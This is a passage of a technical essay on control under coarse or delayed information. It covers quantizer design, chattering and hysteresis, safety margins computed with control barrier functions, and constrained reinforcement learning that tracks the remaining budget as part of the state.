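From most other starting points the motion never repeats. Two starts that differ by 0.001 are 0.002 apart after one step and about half a unit apart after nine. Motion that stays within bounds but magnifies tiny differences like this is *chaotic*. Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, found such chaos whenever an agent applies an ordinary linear control rule to rounded readings of an unstable system. The long-run motion differs substantially from what engineers would predict by treating rounding as added random noise, as they often do. Fu and Xie (2005), in *The Sector Bound Approach to Quantized Feedback Control*, trace the observation of limit cycles and chaos to Kalman in 1956.

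Delchamps also showed that no strategy brings every path to rest at the target, although some can hold the state very close to it for a long time if the system is not too unstable. The example suggests why. The agent has to apply the same action everywhere in a cell that touches the target. If that action is zero, a state slightly off the target keeps doubling its distance until it leaves the cell. Any other action would push away a state that was exactly on target. Since rest is impossible unless the system would return to the target unaided, *On sensor quantization in linear control systems* (2021) instead designs controllers that shrink the region around the target in which the state ends up.

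An agent that only has to respect a limit can tolerate a state that never settles. In the example, the assumed state is never wrong by more than 0.5, so the next state is never more than 1 from the target and always stays within limits at −1 and 1. But equal cells divide the range into more cells than the agent needs, because all of them must be narrow enough for the region near the target, even those far away, where the agent doesn't need that precision.

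### Levels at equal ratios

When the state is far from the target, a large error in the reading is tolerable, because almost any push in the right direction brings the state closer. This suggests a *logarithmic quantizer*, whose cells widen in proportion to their distance from the target.

For a single number with gain $a>1$, a short calculation gives the widest usable cell. Let a cell run from $l$ to $rl$, and let the agent subtract $c$ whenever the state is in it. The state should end up closer to the target than it was, wherever in the cell it started. At the top of the cell this requires $arl-c<rl$, so that the push is strong enough. At the bottom it requires $c-al<l$, so that the push does not overshoot. Together the two conditions give

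$$(a-1)\,rl<c<(a+1)\,l,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r<\frac{a+1}{a-1}.$$

A cell can stretch from $l$ to almost $3l$ when the state doubles at each step, and from $l$ to almost $21l$ when the state grows by 10 percent at each step.

Elia and Mitter established the general result in *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information* (2001). They asked for the coarsest quantizer with which a fixed quadratic measure of the distance from the target shrinks at every step, and proved that it is logarithmic. If $m$ is the product of the magnitudes of the unstable eigenvalues, the ratio $\rho$ of each level to the next larger one must exceed

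$$\rho_{\min}=\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

For $m=2$ this is 1/3, which matches the cells from $l$ to $3l$. The same product appears in the data-rate theorem, where the minimum rate is $\log_2 m$. If the designer of a continuous-time system can also choose how often to take readings, the best ratio is the same for every system.

The formula is easier to understand in the version that Fu and Xie gave. With a logarithmic quantizer, the reading $q(v)$ of a quantity $v$ is never wrong by more than a fixed share $\delta$ of the true value:

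$$|q(v)-v|\le\delta\,|v|,\qquad \delta=\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Elia and Mitter's condition then becomes $\delta<1/m$. An agent that steers a doubling system can work with readings that are wrong by almost 50 percent, if the error shrinks along with the distance. Fu and Xie prove that replacing the quantizer with an arbitrary unknown error of this size does not make the condition stricter, so engineers can apply standard methods for uncertain systems. *Finite/fixed-time Stabilization of Linear Systems with States Quantization* (2023) uses the same bound and shows that the state can reach its target in finite time if $\delta$ is small enough.

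How fine the levels must be also depends on whether the agent's actions or its measurements are coarse. Fu and Xie compare an agent that measures exactly but has only coarse actions with one that acts exactly but gets a coarse measurement of only part of the state. The second generally needs finer levels because it has to infer the rest of the state from rounded readings.

A complete logarithmic quantizer has infinitely many levels because its cells keep shrinking towards the target. A real quantizer has finitely many, which leaves a *dead zone* around the target where the reading is zero. The result is *practical stability*, meaning that from anywhere in a large region, the state reaches a small region around the target and stays there. Elia and Mitter show how to build such finite quantizers.

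### One task, five placements

How much placement matters depends on what the agent gives up for having fewer levels. Fagnani and Zampieri, in *Stabilizing quantized feedback with minimal information flow*, compare several schemes for a single number without disturbances. The state starts anywhere between −1 and 1, and the agent has to bring it into a target region $C$ times smaller and keep it there. With a gain of 4 and $C=1{,}000$, their constructions and one that comes from a later paper give these figures:

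| Placement of the levels | Levels | Steps to reach the target region |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cells | 4,000 | 1 |
| Equal cells of two sizes, for two stages | 251 | 2 |
| Logarithmic, distance at least halves each step | 60 | at most 10 |
| Wide cells outside the target region, narrow ones inside | 8 | about 1,000 on average |
| Zooming | 8, plus an out-of-range message | 10 |

The scheme with wide cells outside the target region relies on chaos to bring the state into that region. The wide cells only keep the state between −1 and 1, where it wanders until it lands in the target region and narrow cells hold it there. With a gain of 4, each step has about one chance in a thousand of landing in the target region. Fagnani and Zampieri use this scheme to argue that looking only for the smallest number of levels is naive. The scheme would also be a poor choice for an agent with limits at −1 and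 1, because the state keeps coming arbitrarily close to them and the slightest disturbance could push it past them.

An agent without memory cannot do much better than the logarithmic scheme with the same number of levels. Fagnani and Zampieri prove that if the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of $C$, the expected time must grow at least as fast as $\log C$. This limit does not apply to the zooming scheme, because that scheme has memory.

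### A range that changes over time

In *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems*, Brockett and Liberzon (2000) keep the number of levels fixed but let the agent change the range they cover. Their examples include a camera with a fixed number of pixels and a zoom lens, and a temperature sensor that reports only "too low", "normal" or "too high" but has adjustable thresholds.

Their procedure has two stages. The agent does not know at first where the state is, so it zooms out, widening the range faster than the state can grow until the reading is on the scale. It then zooms in by repeatedly shrinking the range to fit the smaller region where the state must now be. With three levels and a gain of 2, a range of width 9 has cells of width 3, which grow to 6 by the next step. The new range is two thirds as wide as the old one, and after 18 steps it is less than a thousandth of its original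 width. Three levels can therefore bring the state to rest, which even infinitely many equal levels cannot do if their positions are fixed. If the device has only finitely many zoom settings, however, the agent can achieve only practical stability.

Narrowing the range helps as much as adding levels. In *Data-driven control of linear systems using quantized data* (2026), rounding errors add a term proportional to $E^2/N^2$ to the bound on the next state, where $E$ measures the range and $N$ is the number of levels. Halving $E$ or doubling $N$ cuts that term to a quarter.

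*Quantized stabilization of linear systems* (Fagnani and Zampieri, 2007) shows that control can fail if the sensor and the agent no longer use the same zoom. In its example, a satellite camera sends vehicles their positions. Each message specifies one of only five regions, whose scale halves at each step, and the vehicle works out the current scale by counting the steps. A single transmission error can leave the camera and the vehicle with different scales, and the vehicle then becomes unstable. Sending the scale with every message prevents this, but makes the messages as long as those of a scheme without memory.

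Disturbances also make zooming harder. If the agent does not know how large they can be, one may push the state outside a narrow range. Liberzon and Nešić (2007) address this in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems with quantized state measurements* by switching repeatedly between zooming out and zooming in.

The zooming-out stage of Brockett and Liberzon's procedure is dangerous near a hard limit, because the agent does nothing while the range grows. If the state is at 3 and doubles at each step, and the range starts at 1 and quadruples, the first usable reading comes two steps later, when the state is at 12 and has already passed a limit at 10. An agent with a hard limit should therefore start with a range that covers the whole safe set and never zoom in further than the disturbances allow. With three levels, a gain of 2 and disturbances in a range of width 1, it can narrow the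 range to a width of 3, the shortest interval in which three levels can hold the state.

### Bands that double with distance from a limit

Spacing levels by ratios also suits an agent approaching a limit. In this example, which is an illustration and not a result from the control literature, a robot moves towards a wall it must not touch. Its sensor reports the distance only as one of seven bands: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and so on up to 64 to 128. These bands cover all distances from 1 to 100, while a display in whole units would need 100 levels. Covering distances up to a million would take only 20 doubling bands, compared with a million whole-unit levels.

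At each step the robot moves half the lower edge of its band. It never reaches the wall, because the lower edge is at most the true distance. If it starts 100 units from the wall, its distance falls to 68, 36, 20, 12, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, where it stops. A robot that knew its exact distance and moved half of it each time would come within 1 unit in seven steps instead of eight.

The coarse signal makes the robot slower, but each move is still more than half as long as the exact robot's move from the same place, because the lower edge is always more than half the true distance. If all distances within a band are equally likely, the average loss of speed is about 31 percent. Narrower bands reduce the loss but require more levels. If each band's upper edge is 10 percent above its lower edge, the robot loses at most about 9 percent of its speed, but the signal needs 49 levels. Two bands with a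 ratio of 10 between their edges are also safe, but near the top of a band the robot moves at only about a tenth of the exact robot's speed.

Seven bands of equal width do much worse with the same rule. Each is about 14 units wide, so the lowest runs from 1 to about 15, and the robot has to treat every distance in it as if it were 1. The robot gets from 100 to about 13 in four steps, then moves half a unit at a time, which takes another 25 steps. Within the lowest band, it can't tell a distance of 2 from one of 15, although they require very different moves.

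Spacing the levels by ratio stops being useful when distances are about the size of the disturbances. If a gust can push the robot up to 2 units closer to the wall in one step, the rule is safe only in bands that start at 4 or higher. Below 4, the robot has to back away by as much as a gust can push it, whether the distance is 1 or 3, so the two lowest bands and everything below them can be merged into a single level that means "back away".

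The signal must also be precise where the decision changes, which is not always at the limit. A driver who must keep 10 litres and chooses only between driving on and refueling needs a single boundary, at 10 litres plus the fuel it takes to reach a station. Doubling bands that start from an empty tank would put most of their levels below the 10 litres the driver must keep. Spacing levels by ratio makes sense when the size of the right action grows with the distance from the limit, as it does for the robot and may do for an agent that spends a share of its remaining budget.

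### Chattering at a boundary

Wherever the boundaries lie, an agent can get stuck at one of them. A driver who brakes whenever the gap to the car in front is under 30 metres and accelerates when it is over 30 will soon alternate rapidly between the two. Control theorists call this *chattering*. It happens when the action on each side of a boundary pushes the state back across it.

*Discontinuities and hysteresis in quantized average consensus* (Ceragioli, De Persis and Frasca, 2010) gives an example with three agents in a row that try to agree on a common position but see each other's positions only after rounding to a multiple of $\Delta$. The outer two are at $\Delta$ and $2\Delta$, and the middle one is at $1.5\Delta$, on a rounding boundary. If its position rounds up to $2\Delta$, it appears too high and moves down. As soon as it does, its position rounds down to $\Delta$, and it moves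 up again.

In their scheme an agent sends a message only when it crosses a boundary, so a coarse signal should need few messages unless the agent chatters. A chattering agent crosses the boundary constantly and needs a fast channel to report the crossings. In practice, small delays and measurement errors determine how fast it switches, but they do not stop the switching.

*Quantization effects and convergence properties of rigid formation control systems* (2018) names two remedies for agents that must keep set distances from one another. One is a dead zone, a range around the target in which the agent does nothing. The error then settles within a range whose size depends on the dead zone, instead of shrinking to zero.

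The other is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for switching on and switching off. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Between the two, the heating stays on or off depending on which threshold the temperature reached last. If the room warms by half a degree per minute and cools by a quarter, the heating runs for four minutes and stays off for eight. With thresholds only 0.2 degrees apart, the cycle would last 72 seconds instead of 12 minutes. Hysteresis replaces chattering with a slow limit cycle, and the designer chooses between frequent switching and wide temperature swings. The gap also has to be wider than the error in the readings, or errors alone can trigger both thresholds.

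De Persis and Mazenc (2008), in *Stability of quantized time-delay nonlinear systems*, add hysteresis to a logarithmic quantizer by inserting an extra level between each pair of neighbors. With $\delta=1/3$, each original cell is twice as wide as the one below it, as with the robot's bands. The level 100 covers values from 75 to 150, and the level 50 covers 37.5 to 75, so a value near 75 can make the reading jump back and forth between them. With the extra levels, if the reading is 100 and the value falls to 75, the reading changes to an extra level of 75 and stays there until the value falls to 56.25 or rises to 112.5. Since the value changes at a limited speed, some time must pass before the next switch. The quantizer needs about twice as many levels and must store the current one.

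When the boundary protects a hard limit, the gap has to lie on the safe side. The robot should switch to the 4-to-8 band as soon as its distance falls below 8, and return to the higher band only when the distance reaches, say, 10. If it kept the higher band until the distance fell to 6, it would then move by half of 8 and end up 2 units from the wall, whereas the original rule would have left it 4 units away. With the gap on the safe side, the lower edge of the band in use never exceeds the true distance, so the guarantee still holds. However, at distances just under 10, the robot may move by half of 4 instead of half of 8, which raises the most speed it can lose at this boundary from 50 to 60 percent.

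## Safety margins as the price of imprecise or late readings

The robot near the wall treats every distance in a band as the shortest one, so it already keeps a safety margin. An agent can handle late readings in the same way, by assuming the state has moved towards the limit as fast as it can since the last reading. These assumptions make a poor signal safe to use, but they keep the agent from using all the room its constraints allow.

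### Adding up a margin

Suppose the water level in a tank must not exceed 100. The gauge rounds down to the nearest ten, and the level rises by at most 2 per minute. The agent gets a reading every 5 minutes and each time either lets the filling continue or stops it at once.

At a reading of 80, the true level is between 80 and just under 90. It can rise by 10 before the next reading, to just under 100, so the agent may continue. At a reading of 90, the level could already be almost 100, and it could reach almost 110 in five more minutes. The agent may therefore continue only at readings of 80 or below.

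With a cell width of $w$, a fastest rise of $v$, an interval of $T$ between readings and a limit of $L$, the agent may continue at a reading of $r$ only if

$$r+w+vT\le L .$$

The margin $w+vT$ is 20 here, 10 for the rounding and 10 for the wait. Other faults add to it. If each reading arrives 3 minutes late, the level can rise by another 6 before the agent sees it, so the agent may continue only at readings up to 74, which on this gauge means 70. If the gauge can read up to $e$ too low, the margin grows by $e$.

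The table shows the effect of better rounding and more frequent readings. The last two columns give the most room that can be left when the agent stops the filling, for limits of 100 and 99.

| Rounding | Interval | Bits per minute | Margin | Room unused, limit 100 | Room unused, limit 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens | 5 min | 0.66 | 20 | 10 | 19 |
| Units | 5 min | 1.33 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Tens | 1 min | 3.32 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
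| Units | 1 min | 6.64 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Finer rounding takes fewer extra bits to cut the margin than more frequent readings do. Using ten times as many levels only doubles the data rate, while reading the gauge five times as often multiplies it by five, and both changes cut the margin by about the same amount. But finer rounding soon stops helping, because even with an exact gauge the margin must include the 10 units that cover the wait between readings.

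However, a smaller margin does not always let the agent use more room. With a limit of 100, the agent has to decide at a level of 90. The gauge in tens has a boundary there, so rounding to units gains nothing. A warning light that came on at 90 would work just as well, with one bit every five minutes. With a limit of 99, the agent has to decide at 89, where the gauge in tens has no boundary. It must therefore stop at any reading of 80 or more and may waste 19 units. Moving a boundary to 89 would avoid this waste without adding levels.

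More frequent readings can even make the agent stop earlier. Suppose the limit is 100 and the gauge reads in tens. With a reading every minute, the agent sees 90 when the level is between 90 and 92, and it stops there. With a reading every five minutes, it sometimes gets closer to 100 before it sees 90. The agent can avoid stopping early by remembering the previous reading. If the gauge showed 80 a minute ago and shows 90 now, the level is below 92, and the agent can safely continue for four more minutes.

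The margin for the wait covers the fastest possible rise, so it leaves the most room unused when the level rarely rises that fast. If the level usually rises by 0.5 per minute, the agent usually stops between 90 and 92.5. A learning agent that cannot see its remaining budget may also develop a margin that nobody calculated, by learning to leave part of the budget unspent.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

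An agent that can only continue or stop has to stop early. One that can choose its speed can slow down as it approaches the limit, and a *control barrier function* tells it by how much. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the tank, $h(x)=100-x$ is the distance to the limit. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use the condition

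$$\dot h(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0 ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the limit $h$ may fall quickly, near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. Outside the safe set $\alpha(h)$ is negative, so $h$ has to rise, which brings the state back. A function $h$ qualifies only if every state has an action that meets the condition.

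Suppose the agent sets the filling rate $u$ itself, and $\alpha(h)=0.1h$. The condition becomes $u\le0.1(100-x)$, so the agent may fill at 4 per minute when the level is 60, at 1 per minute when it is 90, and not at all at 100. The robot that moved half the remaining distance followed the same kind of rule in discrete steps.

Engineers mostly use the condition in a *safety filter*. Some other controller, which may know nothing about the limit, proposes an action $u_{\text{nom}}$, and the filter replaces it with the closest action that meets the condition:

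$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))\ge0 .$$

If the controller always proposes 2 per minute, the filter changes nothing until the level reaches 80. It then allows 1.5 per minute at 85 and 0.5 at 95. In most of this work the action enters the dynamics linearly, as $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, so the condition is linear in $u$ and a computer can solve the problem many times a second.

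The guarantee depends on the filter having the exact state at every moment. If the true level is 99 and the gauge shows 90, the filter allows the level to rise by 1 per minute. At that rate, the level reaches 104 after five minutes without a new reading.

### Keeping the estimate inside a smaller set

Many agents have only an estimate $\hat x$ of their state, computed from noisy measurements. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) gives a rule for keeping such agents safe. Suppose the estimate is always within $e$ of the true state. Let $\bar h_e$ be the highest value of $h$ among points within $e$ of the safe set's boundary. If $h(\hat x)$ always stays above $\bar h_e$, the true state never leaves the safe set.

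The true state moves continuously, so it would have to cross the boundary to leave. At that moment the estimate would be within $e$ of a boundary point, so $h(\hat x)$ would be at most $\bar h_e$, which contradicts the assumption.

For the tank with an error of up to 3, $\bar h_e$ is 3, so the agent has to keep the estimated level below 97. With limits at −1 and 1, $h(x)=1-x^2$, and an error of up to 0.1, $\bar h_e$ is $1-0.9^2=0.19$, so the estimate has to stay between −0.9 and 0.9.

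Clark estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with measurements. Because the noise is normally distributed, no bound on the estimation error is certain. If the error has a 95 percent probability of staying below $e$ throughout a run, a controller that keeps the estimate in the smaller set keeps the true state safe with at least that probability. A constraint that must hold almost surely would require an error bound that never fails.

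### The time between readings

Even with exact readings, a filter can break the limit between them, because the agent holds each action until the next reading while the state keeps moving. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, calculate how wide a strip of the safe set the agent may lose for this reason. One of their examples is a vehicle that steers around an obstacle with a radius of 10. The smallest margins that three conditions allow, measured in $h$, are:

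| Condition | $T=0.1$ | $T=0.01$ | $T=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | $1.2\times10^{42}$ | 420 | 0.010 |
| Same approach, tighter bound on movement | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Bound on the second derivative of $h$ | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

At the longest interval, the earlier method gives a margin too large to be useful, even though the vehicle is in no unusual danger. The margin is this large because the method relies on a loose estimate of how far the state can move, and that estimate grows exponentially with the interval.

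The second condition's margin is the distance the state can travel during the interval $T$ multiplied by the fastest change in the barrier condition per unit of distance, so it is proportional to $T$. The third condition uses the current rate of change of $h$ to predict $h$ along a straight line, so its margin only has to cover the prediction error. This error is at most $\tfrac12MT^2$, where $M$ bounds the acceleration of $h$ towards the limit. Cutting $T$ to a tenth therefore cuts this margin to a hundredth.

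In the tank example, the margin of 10 for the wait was set as if the agent knew nothing about the current rate of rise. If it knows the rate, and the rate can increase by at most 0.1 per minute each minute, a five-minute wait adds at most 1.25 to the predicted rise. Halving the wait reduces this to 0.31. Rounding is then the larger problem, and more frequent readings help little.

Breeden and colleagues also tested whether the vehicle could pass through a corridor only 0.3 wide. It got through with the third condition, but with even the best of the other methods it stopped in front of the corridor.

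An agent usually has to allow for both errors in its readings and the time between them. In *Control Barrier Function Meets Interval Analysis*, Zhang, Walters and Xu (2021) calculate a new margin for both at every reading. Their method takes all the states consistent with the reading and encloses every state the system could reach from them before the next reading. It then finds the most that the left side of the barrier condition could decrease within this enclosure, and the filter raises the condition's threshold by that amount. The tank's margin has the same two parts, but this method also works for nonlinear systems.

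The enclosure may be too large but never too small. An overly large one makes the agent more cautious than necessary and sometimes leaves it no permitted action. A tighter enclosure takes longer to compute, and the agent needs the result before the next reading. In one simulation with a reading every 0.02 seconds, the calculation took 0.018 seconds on average, which left little time to compute a tighter enclosure.

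Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small quadcopter that followed a path for about 20 seconds and had to stay inside a virtual box. With 50 control updates per second, an ordinary filter let it cross the limits at some extreme points of the path. The filter with the extra margin kept it inside at both 50 and 100 updates per second. In a simulation of a mass on a spring, larger measurement errors led to larger violations under the ordinary filter and more cautious behaviour under the one with the extra margin.

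### Small errors, large errors and jumpy control

These margins all depend on a bound on the error, and designers often have to guess it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues faced this problem in 2020 with robots that estimate their state through learned perception. Their *measurement-robust* barrier functions subtract from the left side of the barrier condition a term of the form

$$\delta(\hat x)\,\big(c_1+c_2\|u\|\big),$$

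where $\delta(\hat x)$ bounds the error, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how quickly the parts of the condition change from one state to another. The margin grows with the size of the action because an agent that is unsure of its state is also unsure what a strong action will do.

Nanayakkara and colleagues point out limits of this approach. The designer has to know the error bound in advance. If the bound is large, no action may satisfy the condition, even where an ordinary barrier function exists. If the real errors exceed the bound, the method guarantees nothing. In their one-dimensional example, the state starts slightly outside the safe set and grows without limit if the error exceeds a certain size.

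Their own *robust control barrier function* needs no error bound to build the controller. It requires

$$\dot h(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))\ge\gamma_1y+\gamma_2y^2 ,$$

where $y$ measures how strongly the action affects $h$, and the designer chooses the positive numbers $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. An agent with a wrong estimate takes a slightly wrong action. If the action is off by at most $d$, then $\dot h$ is off by at most $yd$. As long as $d\le\gamma_1$, the first term covers this completely, and the original safe set remains safe. For a larger $d$, the uncovered part is $(d-\gamma_1)y-\gamma_2y^2$, which is never more than $(d-\gamma_1)^2/(4\gamma_2)$, whatever $y$ is. The state may then leave the original set, but it stays in the enlarged set where

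$$\alpha(h(x))\ge-\frac{(d-\gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2}.$$

With $\alpha(h)=h$ and $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=1$, the agent keeps $h\ge0$ for action errors up to 1, $h\ge-0.06$ for an error of 1.5, and $h\ge-1$ for an error of 3.

If the controller's action changes by at most $K$ per unit change in the estimate, an estimation error of $\delta$ produces an action error of at most $K\delta$. The original set therefore stays safe for estimation errors up to $\gamma_1/K$. When no single $K$ holds everywhere, the result covers only a bounded region, and above a second error threshold even the enlarged set has no guarantee. The designer still needs to know the error to tell which guarantee applies.

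Nanayakkara and colleagues warn against making $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ as large as possible, and recommend starting with small values and raising them step by step. Very large values make the controller change its action drastically after a tiny change in the estimate. This increases $K$, which may reduce the error that the agent can tolerate. If doubling $\gamma_1$ triples $K$, for example, the tolerated error falls by a third.

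Large values also waste room. In one simulation, a vehicle tries to follow a path that leaves a corridor, while an artificial error always makes it appear closer to the centre than it is. With an ordinary filter, the vehicle leaves the corridor at an error of only 0.1. The quadratic term alone makes the violations smaller but does not prevent them. With both terms, the vehicle stays inside up to a certain error, but when $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are both 2 and the error is 0.1, it stays near the centre and no longer tries to follow the path. The errors in these simulations always point in the most dangerous direction, which makes them a demanding test of safety. Random errors would partly cancel out, so the same margin would look even more wasteful.

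### Designing the controller together with its channel

A controller that reacts strongly to its estimate also amplifies errors from an unreliable channel, so a designer who fixes the controller first and then adds a margin for the channel may make the margin too large. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Synthesis of Safety Controller for Networked Control Systems*, choose the controller and the margin together. Their algorithm searches for a controller and an ellipse inside the safe set such that, without errors, each step would move every state in the ellipse into a smaller copy of it. The gap between the two ellipses is the margin, and it must be wide enough for the disturbance and the communication error combined.

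The example is a truck that pulls a trailer on a spring and damper. The distance between them may deviate by up to 2 metres, their relative speed must stay within 2 metres per second, and the truck can accelerate by at most 4 metres per second squared. In the simulation, the channel lost 30 percent of the messages, rounded values to multiples of 0.05, sent only at every second time step and delivered two time steps late. The state stayed inside the ellipse in all 100 runs of 200 time steps.

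The example is easy, however, because the truck and trailer settle down without any control. The eigenvalues of the uncontrolled system are about 0.49 and 0.20, so the data-rate theorem would require no information. An unstable system would be a more convincing test. The published numbers also fail the method's condition. The ellipse has a radius of about 2 and its smaller copy is 95 percent as large, which leaves a gap of 0.10, but the bounds on the disturbance and the communication error add up to 0.12. The errors in the simulation were small enough to fit within the gap. The simulation is therefore better evidence for this controller than the proof.

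### When the agent cannot brake at once

So far the agent could always take the action that the filter required. Now suppose the tank has a slow valve, which can reduce the filling rate by at most 0.1 per minute each minute. If the rate is 2 per minute, the valve takes 20 minutes to close, and the level rises by another 20 while it closes. The margin therefore grows from 20 to 40, and the agent may continue only at readings of 60 or below.

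The level alone is now a poor status signal. At a level of 85 and a rate of 1, the agent can still stop at 90. At the same level and a rate of 2, the water will reach 105 whatever the agent does. Even an exact level gauge therefore has a blind spot at 85. A suitable barrier function has to include the rate $v$, as in

$$h=100-x-5v^2 ,$$

where $5v^2$ is the rise while the valve closes. This $h$ is 10 in the first case and −5 in the second.

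For more complicated systems, such a formula is hard to find. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a prediction. The designer provides a backup controller and a small backup set in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. At each moment, the computer predicts the path the backup controller would take from the estimated state and surrounds it with a tube wide enough to contain the true path. The filter permits an action only if the tube stays within the limits and ends in the backup set. If no action passes this test, the agent switches to the backup controller, which can still keep the true state safe.

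In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves along a line between −2 and 2 with an acceleration of at most 2. It measures only its position, with an error of up to 0.02, and its initial estimate of position and speed may be off by 0.2. An error in speed becomes an error in position over time, so by the paper's formula an initial error of 0.2 grows to about 0.48 over a two-second prediction. As the agent collects measurements, the tube narrows and the agent regains some of the room it gave up at the start.

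The other example is a spacecraft that may not spin faster than 0.1 radians per second and can apply a torque of at most 0.03 newton metres about each axis. Its gyroscope can be wrong by up to 0.01 radians per second and its first estimate by up to 0.02. A backup filter that treated the estimate as exact let the spin exceed the limit. With the tube, the spin stayed below the limit and the torque stayed within its bounds. The filter never ran out of permitted actions in either example, so the simulations did not test the switch to the backup controller.

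### When no margin is wide enough

If the agent reads the original tank's gauge only every 50 minutes, the margin is 110. That is more than the tank's full range of 0 to 100, so the agent is not allowed to start filling even an empty tank.

A second limit makes this happen sooner. Suppose the level must also stay above 75 and can fall by 2 per minute as well as rise. The agent can safely wait five minutes only if the level is between 85 and 90. A gauge that reads in tens can never confirm this, but one that reads in units can. If the lower limit is 81, the level would have to be both above 91 and below 90, which is impossible, so only a shorter interval helps, even with an exact gauge. More precision stops helping here for the same reason that the required number of levels grew without bound as the slack shrank.

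Breeden and colleagues give an upper bound on the interval between readings. Suppose the agent can always find an action that moves it away from the boundary at a speed of at least $m$. Over an interval $T$, this moves it at least $mT$ away, and acceleration towards the boundary can reduce that distance by at most $\tfrac12MT^2$. The agent therefore ends the interval no closer to the boundary than it started if $T\le 2m/M$. If this condition and a similar one for states further inside both hold, a safe action exists at every reading.

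A safety margin can't help an agent that is already too close to its limit and approaching it too fast, such as the tank with the slow valve at a level of 90 and a rate of 2. The agent has to apply the margin earlier, by approaching the limit more slowly.

Limits on the action also restrict how much error a design can tolerate. In the spacecraft example, the backup controller must react strongly enough to counteract estimation errors without needing more torque than the spacecraft has. With the published constants and an error of 0.01 radians per second in the backup set, any gain between about 0.10 and 0.27 per second meets both conditions. The minimum gain rises with the error, and at about 0.017 radians per second the range of workable gains disappears. The conditions are stricter than necessary, so the spacecraft might still be safe with a somewhat larger error, but this design could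 no longer guarantee it.

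## What happens when a learning agent cannot see its remaining budget

When a limit applies to a running total, an agent cannot tell from the present state how much of its budget it has used. In *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards and costs, the designer can choose whether the agent sees a record of its past costs. How much the agent loses without this record depends on whether the limit is an average constraint or an almost-sure constraint.

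### Ten litres for two legs

Suppose a driver may use at most 10 litres of fuel on a trip with two legs. The first leg takes 2 or 8 litres with equal probability, and the driver cannot tell which without a fuel display. For the second leg, the driver chooses between a motorway, which takes 8 litres and saves an hour, and a back road, which takes 2 litres.

If the limit must hold on every trip, a driver with a display takes the motorway when the first leg used little fuel and the back road when it used a lot. Every trip then uses exactly 10 litres, and half the trips save an hour. A driver without a display must always take the back road, because the motorway might bring the total to 16 litres. These trips use 7 litres on average, and none saves an hour.

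If the 10-litre limit applies only to the average over many trips, the display makes no difference. The driver without one can toss a coin at the junction to decide whether to take the motorway. The possible totals are 4, 10, 10 and 16 litres, all equally likely, so the average is 10 and half the trips save an hour. The driver with the display cannot do better, because trips average 7 litres without the motorway and the motorway adds 6, so at most half the trips can use it.

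The same holds for average constraints in general. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trace the result to a theorem in Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. Under an average constraint, some optimal policy ignores the cost so far. To see why, take any policy $\pi$ that uses the whole history, and build a second policy that chooses action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ with probability

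$$\pi'(a\mid s,t)=\mathbb{P}_\pi(a_t=a\mid s_t=s).$$

At every step, the two policies have the same probability of being in each state and taking each action there. Expected total reward and expected total cost depend only on these probabilities, so they are the same for both policies.

An almost-sure constraint also depends on which costs occur together in one run, and the second policy does not preserve those combinations. For example, the coin toss sometimes combines a high-cost first leg with the motorway. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) note in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that under such a limit, a policy that ignores past costs may be worse than the best policy or even break the limit.

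The result for average constraints requires that the agent can randomize and that its state contains everything that affects what happens next. In a run of fixed length, the agent may also need to know the time step.

### The budget as part of the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent the missing record through state augmentation, which means adding a quantity to what it observes. The name is short for "safety augmented". Let $d$ be the budget, $l_t$ the cost at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor for costs. After step $t$, the remaining budget is

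$$w_t=d-\sum_{m=0}^{t}\gamma^m l_m .$$

To update $w_t$, the agent would need to know the time step, because the weight $\gamma^t$ keeps changing. Sootla and colleagues therefore use the rescaled budget $z_t=w_{t-1}/\gamma^t$, which gives

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{w_{t-1}-\gamma^t l_t}{\gamma^{t+1}}=\frac{z_t-l_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d .$$

The next value depends only on the present value and the present cost. Without discounting, the update is plain subtraction.

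The agent also needs a reason to care about the budget. Because costs are never negative, the limit on the total amounts to requiring $z_t\ge0$ at every step. The method builds this into the task cost $c$, which the agent tries to minimize:

$$\tilde c_n(s,z,a)=\begin{cases}c(s,a)&\text{if } z\ge0,\\ n&\text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

If the penalty $n$ were infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost would respect the limit with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that if such a policy minimizes the reshaped cost, it is also the best policy under the almost-sure constraint. For finite $n$, some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$, so standard learning algorithms can search for it. As $n$ grows, its value approaches the optimal value under the infinite penalty. Real agents train with a finite $n$, so the policy that minimizes their expected cost may still exceed the limit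 on rare occasions.

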